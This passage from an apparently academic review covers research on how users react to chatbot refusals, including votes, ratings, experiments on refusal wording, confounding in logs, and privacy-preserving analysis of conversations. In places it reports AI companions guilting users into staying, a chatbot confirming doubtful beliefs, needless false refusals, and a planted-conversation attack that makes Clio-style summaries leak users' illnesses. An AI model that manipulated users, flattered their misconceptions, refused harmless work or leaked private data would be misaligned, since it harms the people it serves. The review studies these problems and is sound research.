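Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to study how refusals affect competition between models. They fit a discrete choice model, a standard tool in economics that infers how much people value each option from what they choose. In its simplest form, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

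Pr(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)),

where V is the average value of an option. The better option usually wins, but not always, because individual tastes vary.

In the model, a user chooses whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, then judges which chatbot gives the better reply. The model allows for refusals.

An invented example shows how refusals affect a model's expected value. An answer from a proprietary model is worth 2, an answer from an open model is worth 1, and a refusal is worth 0. Both models answer all safe prompts. The proprietary model refuses 80% of risky prompts, so its expected value on those prompts is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The open model refuses 20%, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A regulator then requires both to refuse 50% of risky prompts, which raises the proprietary model's value to 1 and lowers the open model's to 0.5.

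| Share of users choosing | Safe prompts | Risky prompts, separate policies | Risky prompts, uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model | 73% | 40% | 62% |
| Open model | 27% | 60% | 38% |

If a fifth of prompts are risky, the uniform policy raises the proprietary model's overall share from about 67% to 71%. The open model had been attracting people whom the better, proprietary model refused, and the policy removes much of that advantage.

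Kireyev and Vitorino likewise estimate that proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further. They also identify the policies that offer the best available trade-offs between safety and market concentration.

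The other studies take the prompts in a log as given, but in this study a stricter policy can also lead people to write fewer risky prompts. This is plausible for someone who knows their chatbot well. But visitors to a blind comparison site write the prompt before they know which models will reply, so they can respond only to how strict the site's models generally are. The data also can't include the risky prompts that people decided not to write.

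The conclusions about competition also require inferring market shares from votes. Voting for a reply is free, while the choice of a chatbot also depends on price, habit and which app is already on someone's phone. The effect of a uniform policy is therefore a model prediction that votes alone can't confirm.

### Who bothers to rate

Most chatbots show one reply at a time and let users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Few people do, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. In this invented example, 1,000 users get a refusal and 1,000 get an answer:

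| Reply | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 500 | 10 (2% rate) | 500 | 50 (10% rate) | 17% |
| Answer | 800 | 40 (5% rate) | 200 | 10 (5% rate) | 80% |

Half of the refused users are satisfied, but only 17% of their ratings are positive, because dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave a rating. The true difference in satisfaction between answers and refusals is 30 percentage points, but the difference in positive ratings is 63 points. For answers, the share of positive ratings matches the true satisfaction rate, even though only 5% of those users gave a rating. A low response rate does not bias the results if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond.

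If the analyst knew how often each group rates, weighting would fix the problem. Each thumbs-up on a refusal would count 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times and each thumbs-down 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 times, which gives 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied users. But the analyst can't calculate those rates from the log, because it doesn't record how the other 940 refused users felt. Without further assumptions, the analyst can conclude only that the true share of satisfied users is between 1% (if all 940 were dissatisfied) and 95% (if all were satisfied). An operator could learn more by asking a random sample of users for a rating, although some would ignore the question.

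Side-by-side votes can also be biased by who chooses to vote. If visitors who resent a refusal are more likely to vote than those who accept it, the win rates for refusals in Pasch's data are too low.

### High ratings for replies that may harm the user

Even if everyone gave a rating, people might like replies that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude risked weakening users' own judgment, which they call disempowerment potential. They distinguish three forms:

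- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms a doubtful belief, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user relies on the chatbot for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message that the chatbot wrote.

The study bears on safety behaviors that withhold what the user wants, such as questioning a belief or returning a decision to the user, though it isn't about refusals. One version of Claude screened out conversations with no apparent risk, such as coding help. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because a model that always chose "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe."

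Sharma and colleagues applied this procedure to 563,612 user-rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for each of the three forms of distortion.

Ratings fell well below the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgments. Part of this drop comes from how these conversations were identified, because one of the signs the classifier used was regret, such as a user wishing they had trusted their intuition. The drop therefore doesn't establish that people who follow a chatbot's advice usually regret it. Users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

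Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated other replies. Someone who wanted to hear that their partner was manipulative might have liked a more balanced reply just as much. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that people who give ratings may be unrepresentative and that very good and very bad conversations are probably overrepresented.

The results were similar across topics, so topic is unlikely to explain the high ratings. Timing might explain some of the gap. The thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose an early and a late month have the same number of ratings, with 76% positive in the early month and 84% in the late one, and risky conversations make up 2% of the ratings in the first and 6% in the second. Even if users rate risky and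 other conversations alike within each month, the risky ones average (2 × 76 + 6 × 84) ÷ 8 = 82% positive, compared with 80% overall. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this difference.

### The dispute over satisfaction

Researchers have good reason to use votes or ratings to study refusals, because a refusal is a loss to the person who asked, and that person usually knows best how much it matters. When a chatbot refuses to write a harmless joke, nobody benefits, so the user's annoyance is close to the whole effect.

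If researchers disregard people's ratings for their own good, someone else also has to decide what is good for them. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test conversations, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day asks the chatbot to decide what they should do first. One reply tells them to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. Sharma and colleagues class the first reply as disempowering, but many people would find it more helpful. They acknowledge that deferring to a chatbot isn't always harmful, and that high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

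The strength of the case against relying on user satisfaction depends on who is harmed. When it is the user, the rating may come too early, before they have, say, sent a message or ended a relationship. Asking again a few weeks later could reveal some regret, but not from users who still believe something false.

User ratings don't measure prevented harm to other people, even when they are collected later, and neither does re-engagement. If 1,000 people ask how to get into a locked phone and the chatbot's answer satisfies all of them, the ratings are the same whether they all own their phones or 100 of them want to spy on a neighbor. Some voters prefer refusals to harmful requests, perhaps out of concern for others, but their approval doesn't measure how much harm a refusal prevents.

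The choice of outcome matters in practice because developers train their models on people's preferences, often through a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The thumbs-up data suggest that users strongly favor such replies. The preference model didn't, but using it to select replies didn't steer Claude away from disempowering ones either.

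## Controlled experiments and interviews on refusal wording

Longer refusals won more votes in Pasch's data, but models may have written them in response to different kinds of requests than shorter refusals. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by keeping the request the same and randomizing the wording of the refusal.

### The same question with five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 replies. Each participant put two prepared questions to each of four mock chatbots. Before each question, they read a motive to adopt. Someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions, for example, was either an IT specialist or a would-be hacker. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

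- A direct refusal declines without saying why.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general, deliberately vague information and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the question.

Each participant saw each of the first four styles once and full answers four times. The team rotated which style went with which topic, so the topic can't explain the differences between styles. The table shows each style's average difference from a full answer on seven-point scales.

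| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −1.21 | −0.94 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | +2.31 | −2.19 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | +2.27 | −2.25 | −1.77 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.98 | −2.63 |

Full answers averaged 5.5 for satisfaction, and direct refusals averaged about 3.4 points lower, at about 2.1. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Adding a reason to a refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points and transparency by about 1.5 points. The studies of votes and logs had not settled whether reasons help.

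*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four refusal styles in two earlier studies, one about tasks that a model can't do and one about requests that its policies forbid. Brief denials without a reason also did badly there. Participants found them the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and generally liked replies that redirected them to something else. In the later experiment, redirection did no better than giving a reason, so its appeal may depend on what the chatbot offers instead.

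*Let Them Down Easy!* deliberately uses questions that sound harmless. One asks about the benefits of a balanced diet, and in the malicious version the user wants to write a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. Almost anyone would find it absurd for a chatbot to refuse that question, and even a vague answer is useful. The ratings are therefore best read as evidence about false refusals. Partial compliance would probably lose much of its advantage with someone who wants working instructions for a weapon and gets generalities.

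Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that the models used partial compliance less often than the other styles of refusal. A log may therefore contain too few examples of partial compliance to estimate its effect.

### Whether the user's motive matters

Zheng and colleagues found that motives explained almost none of the variation in most ratings. They also claim that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless motives, but their regression can't support this.

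Half of the participants got refusals only when their motive was malicious, and the other half only when it was harmless. The team calls the first arrangement aligned and the second misaligned. Its regression has terms for the style of reply, the motive, each combination of the two, and alignment. But the style of reply and the motive together determine whether a case is aligned, so many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The individual coefficients therefore have no clear meaning.

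Sums of coefficients are still meaningful when they give the average rating for a combination that participants saw. These averages suggest the opposite. After a direct refusal, satisfaction averaged about 1.7 among people with a harmless motive and 2.4 among people with a malicious one. After partial compliance, it averaged about 4.1 in both groups. Direct refusals seem to have annoyed people more when their motive was harmless.

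Even this is weak evidence about malicious users, since the participants were playing a part and nobody could check whether they stayed in role. They also couldn't rephrase the question, argue or leave, as real users can. Nor did they have to act on their answers about whether they would use the chatbot again. People who rate a refusal 2 out of 7 may still come back the next day, especially if the chatbot is otherwise useful.

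### Replies that keep people writing but not happy

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first tested how companion apps respond when a user says they are leaving. Five popular apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 374 of 1,000 cases, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In an experiment that followed, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. The experiment measured what participants did as well as how they felt.

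After a polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Even when it pretended to grab the user's arm, they sent 1.6 messages.

Curiosity and anger partly explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. This finding is less certain than the main result because the team randomized the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported only afterward. What people wrote is better evidence. The team read 250 conversations in which someone kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

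All of those messages would count as re-engagement in a log. The experiment doesn't involve refusals, but a refusal can also provoke an argument or hint that something is being withheld. If the share of users who stay in the conversation is 5 percentage points higher with one refusal style than with another, an analyst should check what those users write before recommending that style.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

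Interviews can reveal effects that researchers didn't think to include on a rating scale. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals for *Beyond the Single Turn*, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

Several users described a refusal as a break in a relationship. One felt shame when a chatbot called a subject inappropriate. Another mentioned that alcohol now made them tired, and when the chatbot told them to see a doctor, they began to wonder what the company would do with the information. A third got angry at a refusal but later decided the chatbot had been right to recommend professional help. A fourth gave up on ChatGPT and took the same problem to Gemini.

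Users also disagreed about whether gentler refusals are better. One said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, may feel kinder to newcomers, but with experience she came to see them as camouflage. She preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell what was happening. This is a serious challenge to the case for partial compliance, which also hides that the chatbot is withholding something. People may rate one such reply highly but learn to distrust every vague answer after months of receiving them. An experiment would have to follow the same users over many conversations to test this.

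The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, though one said giving only a crisis number can feel like hanging up on someone. Some users had practical objections, including one who avoids 988, the American crisis line, because she fears it will send the police.

In the survey, participants rated the effects of particular refusals from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. Participants were judging scenarios that Tang and colleagues had drawn mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so the ratings don't establish that refusals are neutral in the long run. But the difference is a good reason to ask users about a refusal twice, soon afterward and again some weeks later.

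The interviews suggest other outcomes to measure. An operator whose logs link each user's conversations could check whether people return to the subject after a refusal and whether they write less about themselves. It would need a survey to learn whether they turned to another chatbot, contacted the recommended service, or felt ashamed. There were too few interviews to estimate how common any of these reactions is.

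### Style features that a log analyst could label

To study such effects at scale, an analyst has to label the style of each refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed scheme based on research into how people refuse one another. The analyst first labels whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. For replies that don't comply, the analyst then labels the reason as none, inability, policy or ethics, and finally marks features of the wording, such as an apology or an expression of empathy.

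The team tested whether language models could apply the scheme. Two people labeled 100 replies, 77 of which were refusals, and the team compared their agreed labels with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Feature of the refusal | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses empathy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
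| Apologizes | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Offers to help with something else | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Type of reason | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Condemns the request | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Provides other help right away | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Presents another course as morally better | 0.59 | 0.24 |

An analyst could reasonably begin with the first four. The last two need a hand-coded sample, since Claude found only 6 of the 20 refusals that people had put in the bottom category. Some features were too rare in the sample to be tested well. For example, the two human coders found only two refusals in which an explanation came first, and Claude missed both.

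Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. The results also reveal problems with estimating the effects of style from a log.

Refusal style depends heavily on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. An analyst who pooled several years of conversations and compared refusals with and without an apology would largely be comparing old models with new ones. Comparing refusals within one model version avoids this problem, but some versions hardly vary their style. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, which leaves few explained ones for comparison, and none of the 16 models hedged any refusals.

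Refusal style also depends on the request. Models expressed the most empathy when a prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, although they still condemned the request in about 40% of those refusals. In a raw comparison, whatever people in distress tend to do next would look like an effect of empathy. Labels for apologies and empathy already exist, but the study didn't measure how people reacted, and the effects of both are still unknown.

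### How close log-based estimates come to experiments

Adjustment might remove these biases, but an analyst can't tell from a log alone whether it did. Researchers at online platforms have tested adjustment by running an experiment and then trying to reproduce its result from ordinary logs.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared log-based estimates of ad effects with the results of 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Facebook's system shows an ad to people who are predicted to respond, so those who see it would have bought more than others anyway. The experiments withheld each ad from a random control group. The log-based estimates ignored that group and compared people who saw the ad with people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics.

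The next table gives the median lift, which is the increase an ad caused as a share of what the same people would have done without it.

| Outcome, for example | Experiment | Doubly robust | Propensity score groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The doubly robust method, which uses the same formula as Kireyev's main estimates, did better than grouping people by propensity score but still overestimated the median effect on purchases almost fivefold. In about three quarters of the comparisons, its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the method. Facebook chooses each ad in an instant auction and doesn't keep all the information used in that choice, so analysts can't adjust for it later.

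Another test on Facebook went much better. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In an experiment that hid some of these posts at random, seeing one made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link. A raw comparison from the logs gave 28.5 times, 320% too high. Adjusting for age and gender still left the estimate 231% too high.

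Most of the improvement came from adding the number of links from the same website that the person had shared in the previous six months. This lowered the estimate to 8.9 times, an error of 31%. A model that also included general activity on Facebook and past sharing from 3,703 other websites gave an estimate of 7.4 times, less than 10% above the experimental estimate and statistically indistinguishable from it. Eckles and Bakshy caution that this approach may not work for rare or new behaviors, for which people have little relevant history.

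The equivalent variable for refusals would be how often each user continued after earlier answers and after earlier refusals. Kireyev adjusts only for the prompt. An operator with user accounts could add this history, as long as it used only conversations from before the reply being studied.

The error sizes from Facebook don't carry over directly to refusals. Refusals are easier to study in one respect, because a log often contains everything that determined the first reply. But overlap is usually worse, because Facebook users miss ads for many accidental reasons, while a cautious model refuses some prompts nearly every time. The advertising results are still a reason not to trust an estimate just because it comes from a huge log and a flexible model.

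### Correcting a log with a small experiment

A chatbot operator could run an experiment to measure the error in its log-based estimates. It would pick harmless requests that its model often refuses, randomly answer or refuse a small share of them, and compare the effect of refusing with its usual estimate for the same kind of request.

Suppose the operator randomizes 2,000 such conversations and finds that refusals lower continuation by 5 points. The log-based estimate for the same requests is a 9-point drop, so confounding exaggerates the effect by 4 points. For risky requests, which the operator won't randomize, the log-based estimate is an 11-point drop. If confounding exaggerates that estimate by the same amount, the corrected estimate is 11 − 4 = 7 points.

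The experiment limits how precise the correction can be. With 1,000 conversations in each group and continuation rates near 30%, the experimental estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 95% interval for the corrected loss runs from about 3 to 11 points. The assumption of equal confounding is also doubtful, because people with risky requests differ from other users. Repeating the experiment on several kinds of harmless request would help test it. The correction is more believable if the log estimate is too high by about 4 points for every kind than if it is too high by 1 point for medical questions and 8 for jokes.

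Averaging the two estimates for harmless requests, with more weight on the one with the smaller standard error, does not correct for confounding, because standard errors measure only chance variation. If the log-based estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points, it gets 16 times the weight of the experiment, and the average is a loss of 8.8 points, almost the same as the biased log-based estimate.

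The operator also has to decide how large the experiment should be. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, give a rule for weighing the cost of a pilot study against the risk of a bad decision:

expected loss = n × c + N × ℓ × Pr(the estimate is seriously wrong).

Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c is the cost per person, N is the number of users the decision affects, and ℓ is the loss per user from a wrong decision. Suppose the decision affects a million users and a wrong decision costs 5 cents per user. With a 20% chance of a wrong decision, the expected loss is $10,000. If a pilot with 2,000 people costs $1 per person and reduces that chance to 5%, the expected total cost is $2,000 + $2,500 = $4,500, so the pilot is worth running. In practice, the two probabilities are hard to guess.

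### Simulated users

Persson and colleagues at Spotify devised this rule for experiments in which language models stand in for people. An operator could prompt a model to play thousands of users, show each one a refusal or an answer, and record whether it would continue. This would be cheap and would not expose anyone to dangerous material, but the operator would still need to know when results from simulated users also hold for real ones.

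The simulated users don't have to behave exactly like people, because an analyst can calibrate them. Suppose they continue after 80% of answers and 60% of refusals, a loss of 20 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with a different refusal message, real users continued 40% of the time when their simulated counterpart did and 10% of the time when it didn't. The analyst then predicts that real users will continue 34% of the time after an answer (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 28% of the time after a refusal (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%), a loss of 6 percentage points.

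This calculation assumes surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows a user's characteristics and what the simulated counterpart did, knowing whether the reply was a refusal adds nothing to the prediction. This assumption would fail if real users whose counterparts continue did so themselves after 46% of answers but only 32% of refusals, perhaps because a refusal irritates people in a way that the model doesn't imitate. The true loss would then be almost 16 points. Comparability means that the 40% and 10% from the earlier experiment still apply in the new setting.

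A model's answers also vary by chance, and this noise usually shrinks the estimated effect. Persson and colleagues recommend asking the model several times about each user and averaging the answers.

The team tried the method on 417 experiments by the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the share of real visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten answers, implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect. The two best calibrations raised the estimated drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points. The team concludes that calibration eliminates the error, since the remaining differences could be due to chance, but both estimates are still about a third too small.

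An analyst can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions match the average behavior of real people in each group. A mismatch is evidence against surrogacy, but a match doesn't guarantee that it holds for a new treatment. Persson and colleagues therefore argue that the assumptions are hardest to defend for changes that nobody has yet tried on people, which is where simulation would save the most.

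Refusals are difficult to study with simulated users because a real user can close the window or open another chatbot, while a language model playing a user has no such alternatives. Fine-tuning the model on experiments that included refusals would make surrogacy more plausible, but most operators lack such experiments. Calibrating on ordinary logs instead would reintroduce the logs' confounding. Simulated users may still help an operator choose which of twenty refusal messages to test on people, but only if the model ranks the messages roughly as people would.

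## How privacy protection limits the analysis

Nearly every method so far needs detailed records of what real people wrote. An analyst wants the full text of each prompt, a way to tell which conversations came from the same person, and the time of each message. The same details make a log dangerous to share, so operators remove or blur them before other people can use it. Each protection also takes away something that an estimate needs:

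| Protection | What becomes difficult or impossible |
|---|---|
| Removing user identifiers | Allowing for people who appear many times, or seeing who returns |
| Removing timestamps | Adjusting for changes in the model, or spotting users who start again in a new window |
| Removing personal details from the text | Adjusting for context that influenced the reply |
| Removing conversations flagged as unsafe | Studying most refusals of risky prompts |
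| Releasing only summaries by topic | Adjusting for each prompt |
| Hiding small groups | Studying rare refusals |
| Adding noise | Measuring small effects, or effects in small groups |

### Why removing names is not enough

If the only vet in a small town tells a chatbot that she has just learned she has epilepsy, her neighbors would recognize her from the message even without her name. Even when nobody can identify the writer, a model can often infer things the writer never stated.

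Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who were paid to donate them. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Less than 2% of the flagged messages directly stated age or gender, while a quarter concerned work or education.

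The team then removed every message in which the model detected a statement of the user's age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, and used the same model to predict each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The scores below (weighted F1) combine the share of predictions that were correct with the share of each group's members that the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

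| | Always guessing the most common answer | Simpler classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score is less alarming than it looks because many Brazilians write in Portuguese, which makes their country easy to guess. Some names of places and organizations may also have stayed in the text. Zaman and Garimella state in their introduction that they removed these names, but in their methods section they describe using them only to audit what people disclosed. For age, the language model did only slightly better than the simpler classifier and didn't put any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

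The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain. Such errors are a problem for analysts who want to replace missing demographic data with a model's guesses. If the guessed gender depends on the topic, and the topic also affects refusals, adjusting for the guess doesn't adjust for gender.

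When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's history. Histories averaged roughly 1,000 messages, so 5% is about 50 messages, and a single short conversation probably reveals less. Linking each person's conversations, which analysts must do to cluster by user, therefore also makes profiling easier.

Removing personal details can also bias an estimate. Suppose a nurse and a worried teenager both ask about the lethal dose of a drug, and the chatbot answers only the nurse, because she mentions her job. If the operator deletes that detail before sharing the log, the two prompts look identical. The analyst will then assume that chance determined who got an answer, and will attribute differences between the nurse and the teenager to the answer itself.

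### Publishing summaries instead of conversations

An operator can avoid releasing any text by publishing only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, introduced Anthropic's system for doing this, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
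2. An embedding model turns the answers into numbers, and an algorithm groups similar ones.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

Researchers can also ask multiple-choice questions, which the system tallies. They could ask whether Claude refused and whether the user wrote again, and compare the counts within each type of request.

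Such a comparison can't adjust for differences within a type. For example, a group about getting into locked phones may include both owners and people who want to spy on someone. If Claude refuses the would-be spies more often and they seldom continue whatever the reply, refusals will appear to drive users away, as in the earlier example with unlabeled jailbreak templates. Reading the prompts would let an analyst separate many of the owners from the others, which is impossible with only the counts.

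Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams each studied about 250,000 conversations in this way. In early results from a University of Oxford team, Claude refusing or disagreeing was associated with users pushing back. This doesn't show that refusals caused the pushback, because the result combines refusals with disagreements, and some users may have started the argument before Claude refused anything.

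The minimum group size also makes the false refusals that an operator could most easily fix the hardest to study. OpenAI's comparable system, for instance, publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. If 1,000 people send a certain kind of harmless request and the model refuses 5% of them, the refused group has only 50 people, so the system would omit it from the results.

Researchers also can't check the labels. The hand-coded corrections described earlier require someone to read a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, and Anthropic's researchers don't read any when they use this system. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on WildChat instead, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that nobody validated the original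 system on questions about the model's behavior or the user's feelings, which a study of refusals would need. It also cautions that two runs on the same data produce different groups, so group sizes are poor measures of how common something is.

### A formal guarantee

Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much published results can depend on any one person's data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system with such a guarantee at Google. Take two logs, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any set of possible results E, the guarantee is

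Pr(result in E, given x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in E, given x′) + δ.

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much including your conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including your conversation can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

Urania starts like Clio, by summarizing each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. It then does the following:

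1. A clustering algorithm with added noise chooses the centers of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list prepared in advance, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model writes a description of each group from its most frequent keywords.

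The model that writes the description has no access to the conversations or their summaries, so it can't reveal more than the noisy keywords do.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and checked how many topics in summaries made without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
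| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest private settings. When a language model compared summaries, it picked the private ones in 62% to 70% of cases, but that comparison can't detect missing topics. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics disappeared. Rare topics seem the most likely to have been lost, and those would include many of the requests that models refuse.

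Even the strictest of these settings gives a fairly loose guarantee. The values of ε for the separate steps add up to at least 4, and e⁴ is about 55, so the guarantee would allow adding one conversation to the data to make a given result about 55 times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so it gives little protection to someone who has discussed the same illness in 50 of them.

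### An attack on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could recover private facts from Clio's summaries. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and some invented medical ones. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that made the summaries reveal that person's illness.

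With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right illness for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a guess based only on the known facts. An attacker who answered only after finding a match in the summaries gave an answer for 17% of the targets and was right every time. With Qwen, the most vulnerable family of models, the attacker could answer for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. In one set of tests, 163 summaries revealed an illness, and Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them.

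The attack became much less effective in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2% of the targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. In the tests, the target's conversation was also always in the sample, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and described defenses it was exploring, such as better filtering and restricted access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward." An attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the summaries from the pilot. They couldn't identify any users, though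 they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design. For an ordinary user, the risk from a study like the pilot looks small because the attack is impractical, but that could change as more people gain access.

The team also attacked Urania, which Peter Kairouz worked on as well as the attack. When ε was 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models. When ε was 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both ε values give much weaker protection than operators normally use, so the test mainly shows that the protection weakens as ε grows.

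Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. This will make its summaries safer but also hide more of the rare refusals.

### How much noise a count needs

Suppose an operator wants to publish how many users continued after a refusal. To satisfy differential privacy, it can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The noise has to hide the biggest change that any one user could make to the count, so its standard deviation is

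√2 × (most conversations one user may contribute) ÷ ε.

With ε = 1, this is about 1.4 if each user contributes one conversation and about 141 if each can contribute up to 100. The next table applies both figures to the 5,943 refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo in Kireyev's data.

| Conversations allowed per user | Noise in the count | Noise in the continuation rate, all refusals | Noise in the rate for one of 100 query types |
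|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.02 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 141 | 2.4 points | 238 points |

The overall rate remains useful even in the second row. Kireyev's estimate for this model, a loss of 13.4 points, already has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Noise of 2.4 points would raise the standard error to about 4 points.

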